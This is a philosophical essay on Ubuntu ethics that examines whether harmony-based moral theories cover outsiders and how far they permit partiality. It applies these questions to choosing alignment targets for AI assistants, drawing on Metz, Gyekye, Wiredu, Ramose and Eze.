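# Partiality and Outsiders in Ubuntu-Based AI Ethics

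## Ubuntu, harmony and the question of outsiders

Ubuntu is a southern African ethical tradition that ties being a good person to living in harmony with others. It is usually summarised by the maxim *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, or "a person is a person through other persons". Some writers on artificial intelligence have begun to mention the tradition, mostly because so much of the field starts from the individual and their preferences. An AI system that served harmony instead would have to consider the people around its user, but it is much less clear how far that concern should extend. The system might favour its user's family, town or nation over strangers, or it might have to treat every human being as part of one community. On the narrower reading, an outsider is anyone who does not belong to the relationship or community whose interests the system favours.

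### The maxim, the practice and the theory

The word *ubuntu* belongs to the Nguni languages, which include Zulu, Xhosa, Swati and Ndebele. Shona speakers in Zimbabwe say *hunhu*, and Sotho and Tswana speakers say *botho*. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz (2019) translates *ubuntu* literally as "humanness" in *The African Ethic of Ubuntu*. A person can have more or less of it. Speakers praise a generous woman by saying that she has ubuntu, and they may say "He is not a person" of a man who behaves badly, as a judgment on how he lives rather than a claim about his biology.

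The maxim has a descriptive sense and a prescriptive one. The descriptive sense is that people learn how to be human from other people, which is true of bad people too. Desmond Tutu, the archbishop who chaired South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, used this sense when he wrote that "none of us comes fully formed into the world" (quoted in Buckingham's *Desmond Tutu, Ubuntu and the Possibility of Hope*). The prescriptive sense adds that people should become real persons by relating to others in the right way, but the maxim does not specify which others.

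The maxim's link with the word *ubuntu* is also younger than most people assume. In his doctoral research, the Danish philosopher Christian Gade found the word in texts from 1846 onwards (Gade, 2013). Until 1950, writers always seem to have meant a human quality, something like kindness or good character. Some started to call it a philosophy, an ethic or a worldview only later in the twentieth century. Gade found nobody who explained ubuntu through the maxim before the 1990s, when South Africa was coming out of apartheid. The interim constitution of 1993 included the phrase "a need for ubuntu but not for victimization", and the word then spread quickly. Gade's search of Google Books found 194 uses for 1993 and 12,600 for 2009. He raises the possibility that the maxim caught on because a doctrine of interconnected persons made a good argument against segregation, though he declines to guess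 further at anyone's motives.

Dorothea Gädeke (2019), in *Relational normative thought in Ubuntu and Neo-republicanism*, distinguishes three meanings of ubuntu: a worldview and way of life that scholars ascribe to African societies, a political discourse that grew up around the liberation of Zimbabwe and South Africa, and a concept in academic philosophy. For the question of outsiders, the main risk is moving from the way of life to the philosophical concept without noticing.

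Ubuntu as a way of life consists of acts such as helping strangers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hunhu/Ubuntu in the Traditional Thought of Southern Africa* reports that Korekore-Nyombwe hosts in northern Zimbabwe would give strangers water before being asked for directions or a place to sleep. Cecil Mlanjeni, a victim of apartheid-era abuses whom Gade interviewed in 2008, explained ubuntu by saying that he would show a visitor lost in his area the road or take him there, and that if he had no transport himself, he would find somebody who did.

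A moral theory based on ubuntu is different from the practice, since a person could assess the theory on its merits without ever having been near southern Africa, or practise ubuntu all her life in a Zulu village without having heard of the theory. In "Toward an African Moral Theory", published in 2007 and revised for Ukpokolo's *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (2017), Metz says explicitly that he is not reporting what most Africans believe. He starts from twelve moral judgements. He takes six to be as common in the West as in Africa, such as that it is wrong to kill innocent people for money, and six to be more common in Africa, such as that a group should look for consensus and not simply outvote its minority. He then compares six candidate principles from the literature to see which best explains all twelve judgements, and settles on one that makes an action right insofar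 as it promotes harmony.

Philosophers also disagree about what such a theory should be about. Gädeke reads Mogobe Ramose, who wrote *African Philosophy through Ubuntu*, as offering an account of the good person, and Metz as offering an account of right action.

Wim van Binsbergen (2001), in *Ubuntu and the globalisation of Southern African thought and society*, emphasises the gap between practice and theory more strongly. He argues that academic Ubuntu is a modern, globalised reconstruction of ideas that are implicit in village and family life and whose age is hard to determine. Such a reconstruction can still be a good theory. But it follows that a custom of giving water to strangers cannot establish how the theory requires people to treat them, and that a philosopher's universal principle is poor evidence of how any village treats strangers.

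### Harmony and its two parts

Metz's account of harmony, which he also calls communal relationship, is the most worked-out one available, and it has two parts.

For Metz, identity means sharing a way of life and thinking of oneself as part of a "we". He explains in his essay that I must consider myself part of the group and the others must consider me part of it too, so nobody becomes a Zulu just by saying "we Zulus". The members must also share some goals and coordinate their actions to achieve them. Families, clubs, churches, firms and nations all qualify, to different degrees.

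Solidarity is caring for other people's quality of life for their sake. It includes wishing them well and acting to help them, and also the feelings that go with this, such as being glad when they do well and sorry when they come to harm. (The essay's own name for this part is "good-will"; "solidarity" is the term Metz mostly uses elsewhere.)

Identity and solidarity can each occur without the other. Metz's example of identity without solidarity is a company whose managers and workers say "we" about the firm and cooperate on its projects, though the workers do not usually work for the managers' sake. A donor who anonymously pays the hospital bill of a sick child in another city shows solidarity without identity. The donor cares about the child, but the two share no "we" and no project. In Metz's own example, two people in separate rooms who cannot communicate each press a button that brings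 the other a meal or some money.

Metz does not think the two parts of harmony, shared identity and solidarity, are equally valuable. Members of the party that enforced apartheid had a strong shared identity, but Metz says that outsiders had no duty to promote it and that members probably had a duty to help dissolve it. He thinks solidarity usually matters more when one has to choose between the two. The best relationships have both, and he compares them to friendship or love in a broad sense. The opposite of harmony is division combined with ill-will.

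Solidarity can extend to a stranger within a minute, as when a host hands over a cup of water. Identity takes longer because it requires both sides to recognize each other and do something together, and most groups that have it also have a boundary between members and outsiders. Metz's essay raises but does not answer the question of whether humanity as a whole could ever be a "we" of this kind.

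### What people owe, and to whom

Partiality is the view that we owe more to those we are specially related to than to strangers. Impartiality is the view that we owe all human beings equal moral consideration. One person can be impartial in one way and partial in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), in its 2026 revision, uses the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition: a person is impartial in a given respect, with regard to a given group, if their actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group benefit or suffer. The encyclopedia's example is a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She treats her children alike and the job candidates alike, but she also gives her own children care that she gives no other child, and hardly anyone would call that a fault.

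Partialists and impartialists can both accept that all people have equal worth, and that a stranger's child matters as much as anyone's, so a belief in equal worth does not settle the dispute between them. Partialists hold that some favouring of one's own is admirable and that no deeper impartial principle explains why. Impartialists either deny that any such favouring is admirable or say that an impartial principle explains why it is. For example, a rule that parents should look after their own children might serve all children best.

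Ubuntu adds a complication because the word "person" can refer to either of two kinds of standing. One is dignity, a worth that every human being has and that others must respect, whatever he or she has achieved. In a 2011 article, Metz grounds dignity in the capacity for community, arguing that typical human beings have dignity because they can identify with others and show solidarity with them. The capacity is enough, so a hermit who never uses it still has dignity.

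The other is earned personhood, the standing a human being gains by meeting obligations to others. Gade quotes the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who holds that a person is a human being who has shown a basic willingness and ability to fulfil his or her obligations in the community, and the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti, who describes personhood as "something which has to be achieved". In this sense, a thief can have very little personhood and still have full dignity. But "he is not a person" may mean either that he has forfeited people's esteem or that he has forfeited their protection. The difference matters to an outsider, who has had no chance to meet any obligations in the community.

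### Harmony as an alignment target

Engineers call an AI system "aligned" when it does what it should, but this only means something once somebody has said what it should do and for whom. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) therefore treats alignment as relative to a specified target, and treats choosing that target as a normative problem, separate from finding out what people in fact want. An alignment target is the set of values or interests that developers build a system to serve. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists the usual candidates: instructions, intentions, preferences (as people's choices reveal them, or as they would be with better information), interests and values.

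All of these can be read as belonging to one user, and the case for something like harmony begins there. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* asks whether developers should consider only the user or also the well-being of other people. It holds that, at a minimum, there must be limits on what users can get a system to do to non-users. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes "for whom" part of the question of whether a system is aligned. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI that supports human flourishing, suggests that a system may have to look beyond an isolated individual's preferences to a wider harmony.

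*Culture in the Code* (2026) adds a cultural argument that the data behind AI reflects a view of people as bounded, autonomous selves and of a community as merely a collection of them. Its example is ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images, which sorts people into 2,833 subcategories by isolated attributes and leaves out their relationships. The paper names Ubuntu among the traditions that view people differently.

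*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes six criteria for a good alignment target. One is legitimacy, which requires that the people a model affects recognise and endorse the values behind it. Harmony has a clear claim to meet this criterion where people already live by Ubuntu. But the criterion also counts against harmony, because a model affects many people who never use it and who may not belong to any of its user's communities.

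Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI assistant to write a letter forcing his brother out of the family business. A system designed to follow instructions would write the letter, while one designed to promote harmony might first ask about the quarrel and suggest a way to mend it. Now suppose the brothers reconcile by planning together to bankrupt the trader next door with false rumours. The plan has increased harmony between the brothers, but how the system should take the trader into account depends on how its developers have understood harmony.

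### Scope and weight

People tend to confuse two questions about the trader. The question of scope is which beings count morally at all, and the question of weight is how much priority one being's interests get over another's among those who count. The answers can vary independently, so there are four basic combinations.

To see how they differ, suppose a woman is driving to a distant clinic with one free seat. Her neighbour and a stranger at the roadside both need to get there, with the same complaint and the same urgency.

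| Who counts | With what weight | Only the stranger asks | Both ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Equal | The stranger has a claim to the seat | Closeness decides nothing; the driver might toss a coin |
| Everyone | One's own come first | The stranger has a claim to the seat | The neighbour gets it |
| Only members | Equal | The stranger has no claim | The neighbour gets it |
| Only members | Ranked circles | The stranger has no claim | The neighbour gets it |

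The two members-only views give different answers if the driver's sister also asks. She and the neighbour have the same claim if all members count equally, but she goes first if the circles are ranked.

When the neighbour and the stranger both ask for a seat in the car, three of the four views give it to the neighbour, so this choice does not show whether someone thinks strangers count. To find that out, one has to look at the case where only the stranger wants the seat.

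This also means that Ubuntu can be universal and still favour one's own. It is universal in scope if the driver owes the lone stranger a lift, and it gives more weight to one's own if she should take her neighbour when she can take only one. *Ubuntu's Implications for Philosophical Ethics* (Wright, 2021), a summary of a talk by Metz, reports both claims: there should be no "us vs them", yet people should keep up their existing ties before turning to strangers. Given a choice, one should rescue one's mother rather than a young adult stranger. Shona tradition has a similar mixture. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which describes the water for strangers, also records a proverb that advises sharing with relatives because strangers are forgetful.

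The table does not show that interests can be given more or less weight. If the neighbour needs a routine check-up and the stranger has a snakebite, a mild priority for one's own would still give the stranger the seat. If the neighbour gets it anyway, the stranger counts in principle but gains almost nothing from it. An AI system could fail outsiders either by ignoring their interests or by giving them far too little weight, and "parochial AI" is a fair name for both.

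Metz's essay leaves much of this unsettled. Metz observes that most writers on African ethics believe charity begins at home, and he asks whether "home" means lineage, family, existing harmonious relationships, or whoever happens to be near. A prior question is whether every human being counts morally under Ubuntu. If so, do one's own people still come first, and by how much? Where must the favouring stop, for example for a nurse or an official with a queue to serve? If a daughter may favour her mother, may a machine do so on her behalf when it also acts for millions of others? The remaining questions are what Ubuntu-based proposals for AI provide for outsiders, how existing models treat them, whether plain impartial rules would do better, and what an AI system guided by Ubuntu may do for its user's community.

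## Whether Ubuntu covers all human beings

We need a reason to think an outsider's interests count at all before we can say how much weight they deserve. In *An African Theory of Moral Status*, Metz (2011) approaches this first question by asking whom we can wrong. A being has moral status if we owe it something in its own right. If I smash a football, I may wrong its owner but not the ball. Metz thinks moral status comes in degrees. A driver who must hit either a mouse or a man should hit the mouse, and one explanation is that the man has a dignity the mouse lacks.

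Writers on African ethics have offered several grounds for this standing. In a chapter of Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), Metz mentions vital force, ties to a clan or caring community, and ties to the human species as a whole. Metz himself proposes a fourth, the capacity for community.

Suppose three people are outsiders to a village. One is a hermit who has lived alone in the hills for thirty years, another is a fisherman in Chile whom no villager will ever meet, and the third belongs to a band that raids the village for its cattle. All three are ordinary adults, and most people would say that the villagers could wrong any of them. If a proposed ground for moral status excludes one of them, that counts against it.

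### Belonging to an actual community

Metz attributes to Josiah Cobbah and Polycarp Ikuenobe the view that people have dignity through their ties to a clan, or to a specific community that has cared for them or that they have cared for. Taken literally, this view includes even a hermit, since someone must have cared for him as a child. It excludes him only if the tie has to be current.

The fisherman's case raises the harder question of which community a person must have ties to. He presumably has a family in Chile. If ties to any community are enough, he has dignity, and so does the raider, whose own people may care about him. But then it is unclear why a villager should respect a dignity that comes from a Chilean family's care for its own members. If the ties must be with the village, neither man has dignity. Metz's one-line summary of the view is compatible with either version.

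Metz rejects any view that makes moral status depend on existing relationships, because it would exclude Robinson Crusoe, prisoners in solitary confinement, and people whose dealings with others are hostile. Gädeke notes that Metz himself suggested a view of this kind in 2007, that some relationships have basic moral status, but later dropped it because it would give existing relationships a special standing. The raider would fare worst under that version, because his relationship with the village is the opposite of harmonious.

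The problem also arises outside African philosophy. In her early work on the ethics of care, the American philosopher Nel Noddings held that we are obligated to care only for people who can respond to our care. Metz points out that this left people with no duty to care for starving strangers far away, even if they could easily save them. Later care ethicists have mostly dropped the restriction, though Metz complains that they have not replaced it with anything precise.

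### Vital force

In his overview of African ethics in Ukpokolo's volume, Metz describes vital force as an imperceptible energy that comes from God and runs through everything in the universe. On the usual scale, which he sets out, rocks have the least, followed by plants, animals and human beings, then ancestors and other unseen agents, and God has the most.

The hermit, the fisherman and the raider are clearly covered, whether or not anyone knows or likes them, because they have life force simply by being alive and human.

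Some writers who believe in vital force also define right action as whatever increases it, so a person's vital force can apparently rise and fall. If dignity rose and fell with it, a sick person might have less dignity than a healthy one. Someone who bases dignity on vital force would need to say that every living human being has enough of it, and that differences above that level do not matter.

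The more obvious difficulty is that one has to believe in vital force. Metz tries to keep his theory free of controversial metaphysics, but Katrin Flikschuh (2025) argues in *How not to ground an African moral theory* that he does metaphysics too when he derives people's moral status from properties that confer value. She asks whether he has rejected all metaphysical foundations or only African ones. This is a fair objection to anyone who dismisses vital force merely for being metaphysical. But it does not show that the force exists, so a sceptic still needs another reason to respect the raider.

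### The human family and the guest at the door

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *African Ethics*, the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye starts from the maxims of the Akan people of Ghana. One of them, "Humanity has no boundary", literally means that in human flesh there is no edge of cultivation. A farmer has to stop clearing land where another farmer's field begins, but friendship between human beings has no such limit. According to another maxim, every human being is the brother of every other. Gyekye adds that African cultures use the word "brother" for people with no blood tie, and that almost none of the continent's indigenous languages have a word for "race".

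Most of this evidence is Akan and comes from far north of where the Nguni languages are spoken. Gyekye thinks the same values recur, with some adjustment, in other African societies, but his conclusion applies to Ubuntu only if he is right about that.

In Gyekye's view, everyone who is human belongs to the family. The hermit and the fisherman belong whether or not anyone ever visits them. The raider also belongs, even though he treats other members of the family badly.

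Gyekye supports the idea by arguing that African hospitality expresses a perception of common humanity. If people saw humanity as one family, they would treat a stranger who arrived in their village somewhat like a relative, and he cites several writers who reported that Africans did so. Dugald Campbell, a Briton who spent about three decades in Central Africa, wrote in 1922 that a host would give a guest his best house and his evening meal. Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, counted universal hospitality among the achievements of African society. Kenneth Kaunda, Zambia's first president, described talking for hours with any stranger he met, because he believed they had a bond before either had spoken.

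A host might feed travellers without regarding them as his equals. He might expect to travel himself next month, or worry that a mean household gets a bad name, or he might never have thought about why he does it. The guest's privileges might also end with the visit. *African Hospitality*, an article comparing African customs with Christian ideals, quotes a description on which people are "bound" to give food and shelter to members of their own family group, while hospitality to strangers is "also an African custom". If the difference in wording is deliberate, relatives have a claim to food and shelter that strangers lack.

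Gyekye replies that African morality does not recognise the distinction Western philosophers often draw between duties and supererogatory acts, which are good to do but not required. In his view, if an act would help someone, one ought to do it, even if that person is a stranger. He points out that Campbell's host gave up his house "without the slightest thought that he is doing anything extraordinary".

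This is probably the strongest part of the argument, but people also follow etiquette without thinking it extraordinary. It would be more useful to know what happened when a host refused a stranger. If the stranger could complain that the host had wronged him, he had some standing of his own. If only the host's relatives could complain, because the host had embarrassed them, the hospitality looks more like courtesy. None of the three passages describes a refusal.

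Hospitality also covers only people who arrive, so it does not extend to the fisherman in Chile. None of the passages discusses a guest who came to steal cattle. Gyekye accounts for distant people better with the maxim that your neighbour's situation is potentially your own, because he takes "neighbour" to include people in far-off places. In a 1999 lecture in Accra, reported in GhanaWeb's *Concern for Others' Needs a Supreme Moral Value* (1999), he based our obligations to others on shared humanity.

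The hospitality is some evidence that people thought strangers mattered, but the claim that strangers have equal standing depends much more on the maxims and on Gyekye's interpretation of them.

### The capacity for harmony

Metz bases moral status on the capacity for community, a capacity that protects people whether or not they use it. A being can be a subject of a communal relationship if it can identify with others and show solidarity with them. It can be an object of one if typical human beings could identify with it and show solidarity with it. A being that can be both has full moral status, and one that can only be an object has partial status. Metz gives dogs and mice partial status but gives a rock none, since nothing can make a rock better or worse off.

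"Capable" here means capable in principle, without any change to the being's nature. Metz lists some obstacles that make no difference to moral status, and they fit the three outsiders well. People keep their moral status if they choose not to sympathise with anyone, as the hermit might, or if nobody knows about them, like the fisherman. They also keep it if others fear them, find them disgusting or believe false things about them. The villagers may be right to fear the raider, but Metz says separately that acting wrongly does not lower anyone's moral status.

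Metz's view may no longer be relational. Gädeke compares him with the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a relational capacity cannot exist without some actual interaction with others. Metz requires no interaction, which makes the capacity look like an ordinary personal trait, like the rationality that Kantians appeal to. Metz can reply that it differs from rationality in what it is a capacity for. He also has a good reason not to follow Pettit, since requiring actual interaction for moral status would exclude the most isolated people again. He defends his view again in *Defending a Relational Account of Moral Status* (2024).

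### The boundary as a meeting point

Mogobe Ramose and Michael Eze also want to include everyone, but they think cosmopolitanism, the usual way of doing so, has the wrong starting point. Anke Graness presents their arguments together in *Ubuntu and the concept of cosmopolitanism*. Cosmopolitanism is the view that all human beings belong to a single community with the same moral standards, so boundaries between nations or ethnic groups make no moral difference. In the philosopher Thomas Pogge's version, individuals are what ultimately matters, they matter equally, and they matter to everyone.

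Ramose objects to an assumption he finds behind many such theories, that an "I" and an "other" exist independently and philosophers must then bring them together. He argues that things that begin as opposites may repel each other, or may attract and combine for a while before the opposition returns. He also asks how anyone could have survived separately in the first place. He prefers to start from beings already related to one another, though to different degrees.

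For Ramose, a boundary is where the "I" and the other connect and recognise each other, so it does not have to keep anyone out. Similarly, a river can separate two villages and also be where people from both sides meet when they fetch water.

Eze's complaint is more political. In a 2017 article on cosmopolitanism "in the age of xenophobia", he argues that the dominant versions suit an elite of world travellers, while visa rules restrict travel for about eighty per cent of the world's people. If exposure to other cultures makes someone a cosmopolitan, a poor migrant who has crossed several borders and learned the languages has a better claim than most tourists. Eze wants a cosmopolitanism that lets people stay rooted in their own culture. He does not think this forces them to choose between their own kind and the stranger, because "even the stranger is a potential relative".

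Eze explicitly includes foreigners and people whose cultures are antagonistic, so the fisherman and the raider both count. The hermit's status is less clear for Ramose, who, on Gädeke's reading, holds that each individual has intrinsic value but is truly human only in actual humane relations with others. The two claims are compatible if the hermit has intrinsic value even while he fails to live a fully human life.

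"Potential relative" could mean that strangers count now, as people with whom a relationship is always possible, which would be close to Metz's view. Or it could mean that they count only once they have become relatives, which would exclude the fisherman. Eze must mean something like the first, since he says that Ubuntu requires us to recognise the humanity of others whatever their culture or religion. But he also thinks that empathy becomes possible only when we get to know someone, so the villagers would owe the fisherman recognition before they could feel much for him.

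It is unclear how much this differs from the cosmopolitanism that Ramose and Eze criticise. Graness concludes by treating nations, religions and classes as secondary and superficial distinctions. She keeps Pogge's three features and adds a fourth, the relational character and essential sameness of human beings. The dispute therefore seems to be mostly about why everyone counts. Ramose's phrase "to different degrees" might support giving some priority to close ties, but everyone would still count.

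### Whether a community can take standing away

The idea that personhood is earned looks like the part of the tradition most dangerous for outsiders. In a passage that Gyekye quotes, Menkiti says that people have personhood to the degree that they take part in communal life and carry out the obligations of their stations. In his view, small children do not have it yet, and he speaks of their "it-status". He also writes that "it is the community which defines the person as person".

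If protection depended on personhood in this sense, all three outsiders would risk going unprotected. The hermit fulfils no obligations to anybody, and the fisherman has no station in the village. The raider may be a generous neighbour at home, but the villagers would be the ones judging him. People can also lose personhood. Molefe (2017), in *An African perspective on the partiality and impartiality debate*, describes it as a kind of respect based on performance, and says that failing in one's communal duties reduces one to a "non-person".

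Gyekye replies that moral standing does not depend on achieving personhood. A cruel or selfish man of whom Akan speakers say *onnye onipa*, "he is not a person", keeps his rights as a human being and a citizen, and others should still show him moral concern. The criticism only makes sense if he is human, because only humans are expected to be generous. Children also support Gyekye's view, since they have not earned personhood and hardly anyone would conclude that harming them is acceptable.

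The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person* describes Wiredu as holding that full personhood requires economic success as well as meeting one's obligations. A man could presumably miss this standard just because of a run of bad harvests. Gyekye is uneasy about grading persons by their social position at all, and objects that Wiredu's account conflicts with the natural moral equality of human beings.

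Gyekye's separation of standing from achievement seems conceptually right, but the two are harder to keep apart in practice, and Metz thinks even Menkiti conflates them. Menkiti contrasts the African view with Western views that define a person by rationality, will or memory, but those traits are traditionally proposed as the basis of moral status, not as accounts of good character. Metz says Menkiti's words suggest that outsiders lack moral status, but he does not claim that Menkiti would deny it to them.

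The vocabulary does not help settle whether Ubuntu covers all human beings, because *onipa* means both "human being" and "person". Gyekye imagines a hunter who is about to shoot at what he takes to be an animal when his companion stops him by saying that it is a person (*onipa*).

There is some evidence that judgements about who is fully human affect how people want to treat others. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* (2024) cites research in South Africa by Melike Fourie and colleagues, in which people rated some groups as more human than others, in an order that still followed apartheid's racial hierarchy. Lower ratings were associated with less support for policies that promote equality. The ratings were about race, not failed obligations, and a correlation cannot show which attitude came first. But the findings make it harder to assume that calling someone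 "less of a person" will remain only a comment on their character. Elvis Imafidon has a similar concern about medicine, arguing that one cannot tell whether a relational ethic will help or harm "othered" patients without looking at how African cultures understand personhood.

The separation also means that earned personhood cannot protect the raider. His protection must rest on one of the other grounds, which have their own drawbacks.

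### What universal scope costs

Accounts based on vital force, the human family or the capacity for harmony all include the hermit, the fisherman and the raider, as does the relational view of Ramose and Eze. An account based on actual membership includes all three only if past ties are enough and membership in any community counts. But ordinary adults are the easy cases, and the universal readings differ on human beings who cannot take part in relationships at all.

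Gyekye's idea of the human family includes such people without ranking them, but it does not explain why belonging to a species should matter so much. Metz thinks appealing to the bare fact of human life is speciesist, meaning it favours our own species without a good enough reason.

Metz has an explanation, but it leads him to rank human beings. He thinks that severely mentally incapacitated people and extreme psychopaths cannot be subjects of a communal relationship, and so lack a dignity comparable to other people's. He gives them a status between animals and other people because, he argues, typical humans are much more able to identify with them and care for them than they are with animals. As evidence, he cites how much more we already do for them than for animals. In his view, only large differences in capacity affect dignity, and he argues that many autistic people have full dignity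 because they can cooperate with others and act for their sake.

This is an awkward result for a theory that Metz designed to avoid parochialism. The standing of a patient with severe brain damage depends on how readily other people can treat her as one of them, and outsiders have often suffered because people found that difficult. Metz would say that her standing depends on what typical humans could do if they were fully informed about her, so prejudice and ignorance should make no difference. That answer is reasonable in principle, but his evidence is about what people actually do. By that measure, a patient whom everyone neglected would seem to have less standing than one with devoted relatives.

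Gyekye's view is the safest of the three for someone who cares most about including every human being equally, though it explains the least. Metz's view is better for someone who wants a reason that does not rely on species or an unseen force, but it gives some human beings less than full standing. Someone who already believes in vital force can appeal to that instead, provided that every human being has enough of it.

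Whether Ubuntu covers all human beings is still not settled. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* points out that writers who use the term disagree about the exact status of the individual in the community. But anyone who limits moral standing to a community's current members has to explain why a man would lose that standing by moving to the hills.

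## The impartial readings of Wiredu and Gyekye

Even if Ubuntu covers the hermit, the fisherman and the raider, it might still let a villager put her cousin ahead of all three whenever their needs compete. Kwasi Wiredu and Kwame Gyekye seem to resist this. Molefe (2016), in *African Ethics and Partiality*, reads both as impartialists, though he thinks Gyekye wavers and never argues for the position. Wiredu, like Gyekye, works from Akan material, so the doubt about extending Gyekye's work to Ubuntu applies to his as well.

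Wiredu called his larger project "conceptual decolonization". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kwasi Wiredu (1931—2022)*, he wanted to rid modern African thought of both the unsavoury parts of tribal culture and the Western ways of thinking it did not need. Doing both requires a standard for judging customs that is not itself a custom, and Wiredu thought the golden rule was such a standard.

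### Changing places

Akan art has a crocodile with two heads and one stomach. The heads fight over food, though it goes to the same stomach whichever head swallows it. Wiredu takes this to mean that people share a core of basic interests and still have real conflicts, and he thinks the aim of morality is to adjust the conflicting interests to one another. Molefe (2016) explains in *A critique of Kwasi Wiredu's humanism and impartiality* that this harmonising of interests is the means, and human well-being is the end.

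Wiredu calls his method "sympathetic impartiality". Someone considering an action works out whose interests it would affect, imagines herself in each person's position, and asks whether she would welcome the action. If she would not, that counts against doing it. Sympathy gives her a motive to do this, and impartiality means she may not reserve her sympathy for people she likes.

Wiredu applies the test to an old Akan custom of killing servants when a king died, so that they could go on serving him in the afterlife. He asks whether the king would welcome the same treatment if he and a servant changed places. His answer is "Most likely not", and he adds that most people did their best to escape it. The king cannot appeal to his rank, because the exchange includes rank.

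People who imagine exchanging places would exchange family ties too. A man who diverts a stream to his brother's field has to imagine being the farmer downstream, who has no special tie to the brother.

Wiredu states the rule in two ways, as a ban on treating others as you would not want them to treat you and as a demand for "due concern" for their interests. He does not seem to mind which version people use, but the choice matters a good deal to a stranger. The ban protects the fisherman in Chile from fraud and theft, but it would let a villager throw away his letter asking for help paying for an operation. If the villager owes him due concern, she at least has to consider the request from his point of view.

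### Why the rule should reach strangers

Wiredu holds that morality in this strict sense is the same everywhere and that no society can opt out of it. Molefe (2021), in *The “Normative” Concept of Personhood in Wiredu’s Moral Philosophy*, explains one of his examples, truthfulness: if people stopped expecting the truth from one another, no promise, contract or ordinary conversation would work, and social life would break down. Every society therefore needs a rule of truthfulness, whatever else its members believe. Wiredu also objects to calling the golden rule Western, because he regards it as a global principle.

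This argument shows less than Wiredu needs, because a village could survive if its people were honest with one another but cheated every trader who passed through. The threat of social breakdown gives people a reason to be honest with fellow members, but little reason to be honest with outsiders.

The exchange of places protects the trader better, because the villagers affect his interests too and would not want to be cheated if they were in his position. Molefe supplies the underlying premise that, other things being equal, it is arbitrary to count some people's interests for more than others'. A partialist will reject that premise because she thinks a mother has a non-arbitrary reason to count her child's interests for more.

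### Ethics and an ethic

Wiredu thinks the golden rule leaves some practical questions open, such as how to greet an elder or how long to mourn. He separates "ethics", the strict rules that bind everyone, from "an ethic", the code that a particular society has worked out for its own circumstances. An ethic covers matters such as dress, courtship, raising children and burying the dead. Its rules could have been different, and they can change. Wiredu thinks Christian missionaries in Africa missed this distinction when they required converts to adopt European manners as if these were part of the gospel.

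Wiredu illustrates the distinction with a loan and a harvest. Anyone who borrows money and promises to repay it must do so, a rule he says "applies to everyone in the universe". An Akan farmer must also help his neighbour bring in the harvest, but that duty exists only where people have such an arrangement. American farmers who don't help their neighbours in this way do nothing wrong. So a stranger who lends an Akan farmer money can demand it back on the same terms as a cousin could, but he cannot demand help with his own harvest.

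In 2017, Molefe used this distinction to find a place for partiality. He admits that Wiredu never explicitly assigns partiality to an ethic, but he thinks the link is implicit because Wiredu describes the African ethic as communalist, and communalism rests on kinship. On his reading, equal concern for everyone belongs to ethics and favouring one's own belongs to an ethic. Strict morality is the foundation, and custom may add to it but not overrule it. Molefe is interpreting Wiredu and does not assume that Wiredu is right.

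In his test case, two children are drowning, one of them the rescuer's own, and there is time to save only one. The children are equal, so strict morality gives no reason to choose one over the other. The rescuer may then save his own child because of their family tie. Molefe argues that this does not deny the other child's equality, because the tie matters only when equality does not settle the choice.

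On this reading, Wiredu would have the driver with one free seat take her neighbour when the neighbour and the stranger are equally ill. He would agree with the partialist about such ties but disagree once the stranger is clearly sicker.

It is odd to call saving your own child a custom, because a father who tossed a coin to choose between his child and someone else would appal people far more than bad table manners would. Molefe partly accepts this objection. He says he can "somewhat imagine" a human life without friendship or romance, but not one without honesty, so friendship and love are not obligatory in the way that strict morality is.

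Societies seem less able to do without parenthood than without romance, since infants die if no particular person looks after them. Wiredu could say that every society must make sure each child has someone to look after them, and that who that is depends on custom. A father would then have an impartial reason to look after his own child first.

### A funeral and an emergency

Funerals are a good test case for conflicts between the two kinds of rule. In the communities Molefe describes, when someone dies, the neighbours must stay with the family, help pay for the burial, and perhaps house and feed visiting relatives. Suppose a teacher has set aside 500 rand for a neighbour's funeral. The evening before the funeral, she finds a stranger bleeding badly after a road accident, and the only driver nearby wants 500 rand to take him to hospital.

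If the teacher were in the stranger's place, she would want the driver to be paid, because she might die otherwise. If she were in the widow's place, she would want the contribution, but she would lose much less without it. The family might serve a plainer meal or owe the undertaker for a month. So the teacher should pay the driver. Molefe says people may adjust or even abandon a custom in light of the golden rule, and here a small adjustment is enough. The teacher can still sit with the widow, cook for the guests and contribute later.

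If the stranger also wanted the money for a funeral, the two needs would be about equal and custom would give it to the neighbour. If instead the teacher had promised the widow the money and she had ordered the coffin because of that promise, strict morality would support her claim as well as the stranger's. The stranger would still come first, but only because his need is greater, as his life matters more than a late payment.

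The stranger's case also depends on reading the golden rule as requiring people to help others. Molefe lists helping the poor among the duties of the communitarian ethic. If helping a stranger is also only a custom, strict morality does not require the teacher to pay the driver, and the widow's claim might well be stronger.

A bigger problem is that someone always needs the 500 rand more than the widow does. If strict morality always overrides custom, the teacher will never contribute to a funeral. Wiredu's wording leaves some room for contributing, since he asks only for "due" concern and "a certain minimum of altruism", but neither phrase specifies an amount.

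He could also defend the custom as a whole. If people in every village pay for one another's funerals, strangers benefit too, in their own villages. The teacher could then follow the custom except when she comes face to face with someone in an emergency. But it is hard to see why an impartialist should care whether she has met the person.

### Whose good is the common good?

Gyekye uses the same crocodile but focuses more on its stomach, which he takes to represent the common good. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he says that the common good consists of things every human being needs, such as peace, security, freedom, dignity and justice, and is not the sum of whatever individuals happen to want. Since these needs are part of each person's own good, he sees no basic conflict between that good and the common good.

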